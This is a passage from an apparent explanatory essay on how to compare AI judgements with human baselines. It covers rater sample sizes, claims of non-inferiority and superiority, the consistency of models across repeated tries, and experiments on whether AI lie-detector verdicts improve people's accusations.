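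*PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, has a human baseline of 85.27%, based on five people who each answered the same 300 questions. That figure would be accurate to within about 1.8 points if all 1,500 answers were independent, but only to within about four points if the five people tended to struggle with the same questions. They scored very similarly (84.33% to 86.67%), which is reassuring, but five people are too few to show much about how widely people in general vary.

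Researchers therefore need to treat both the cases and the people as samples. When everyone judges every case, the uncertainty of the average human score (its squared standard error) has three parts:

*A / cases + B / raters + C / (cases × raters)*

The uncertainty in a comparison comes from differences in difficulty between cases, differences between raters, and everything else. Adding cases does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight AI systems on 290 items. Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but it would have come first without one of the raters and last without another. With only three raters, no number of items would have made the ranking reliable by the usual standard. Reaching that standard would have taken 27 raters.

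Ignoring differences between raters can also produce false findings. *Who and What?* (2026) reran an earlier analysis of people's ratings, and none of its significant effects remained significant after accounting for some raters giving higher ratings than others.

Other estimates of how many raters are needed vary, but most studies would have too few by any of them. In simulations that compared two models with human ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that one common measure required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. For the DICES conversations, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters on the same measure rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation accounted for each rater's habits.

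A fair comparison can use a single model, because the claim is usually about that model. It still needs many different cases, since asking the model about the same statement ten times shows little about how it would do on a new one.

### Three things "better" can mean

The weakest claim is that a model is no worse than people. Finding no statistically clear difference doesn't establish this, because small studies often miss large differences. Suppose a model judges 58 of 100 statements correctly and people judge 60 of another 100 correctly. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 16 percentage points lower than people's to 12 points higher.

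To support the claim that a model judges as well as people do, researchers have to decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, such as five percentage points, and then show that the plausible range for the difference excludes anything worse. If the model and people are both really right 60% of the time, a five-point limit requires about 1,500 judgements from the model and 1,500 from people.

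To claim that a model is better than the average person, researchers need a plausible range for the model's advantage that lies entirely above zero. They should sample people from the group in question and average their individual scores, not score their majority vote. A model can pass this test and still do worse than many individuals.

The strongest claim is that the model is better than the best people available. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, comes closest to testing this claim. The researchers recruited 24 experts and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems, and the researchers compared the AI systems with the best expert attempt. I know of no test of social judgement that sets up its human comparison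 this carefully.

But picking the top scorer after the test also rewards luck. If 100 people with a true accuracy of 54% each judge 20 statements, the top scorer will probably get at least 16 right, or 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would seem less accurate than the best person, although it is more accurate than all of them. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of cases to find the best people and another to test them.

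### One try or sixteen?

In most tests, a judge answers each case only once. The resulting score can be an accurate average and still make the judge look better than they are, because it doesn't show whether they would give the same answer on another day.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

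The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they would get all 16 tries right for only 85.8% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% on a single try to 92.4% on all 16, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 in a row right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

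These results don't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people answered one question from each group, once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. If their mistakes were random, a typical person would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. The researchers had also picked questions that at least one model had failed and that most people could answer, so the test was not meant to compare people and models on equal terms.

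Inconsistent judgements of conduct are also unfair, as when the colleagues blamed Maria but not Tom for leaving a meeting early.

### Do better verdicts lead to better decisions?

A more accurate model helps only if people use its verdicts well. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. The researchers trained a classifier on these statements, using Google's older language model BERT. Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were lies, and they earned 50p for a correct answer.

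| Who judged | Statements called lies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People without the detector | 19% | 46% |
| People who all saw its verdict | 30% | 56% |
| People who could buy its verdict for 5p | 32% | 51% |
| The detector alone | 64% | 67% |

About a third of the people who could buy the detector's verdict did so. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of these buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of the people who saw it without asking. The buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with, since people in another group who asked for the verdict but didn't get it weren't clearly more likely to accuse than people who hadn't asked. People were more likely to ask if they thought the detector was better than they were.

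This detector flagged 81% of the lies, but also 47% of the true statements. Flagging more statements might be useful when half of them are lies, but where lies are rare, most of the statements it flagged would be true.

People can also be less accurate than a good detector even after seeing its verdicts. In Loconte and colleagues' study of confident accusations, 373 people each saw a detector's verdicts on ten statements and then gave their own. According to *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026), the better of two detectors was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its verdicts were right only 76% of the time. With a detector that was right 54% of the time, people were right 57% of the time.

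That headline is a bit unfair to the people. They would probably have been right about 54% of the time without help, so the good detector seems to have improved their judgement a lot, though they would have done even better by copying its answers. They also had no money at stake, and accusing someone when you lose nothing by being wrong isn't much like making a real accusation.

Reluctance to accuse doesn't extend to every harsh verdict. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grade if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it.

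Maria's company therefore can't work out a model's benefit from its accuracy alone. It has to compare the decisions its managers make with the model to those they make without it. In the experiment with weekend plans, the detector was 20 points more accurate than people, but showing everyone its verdicts improved their decisions by only 10 points.
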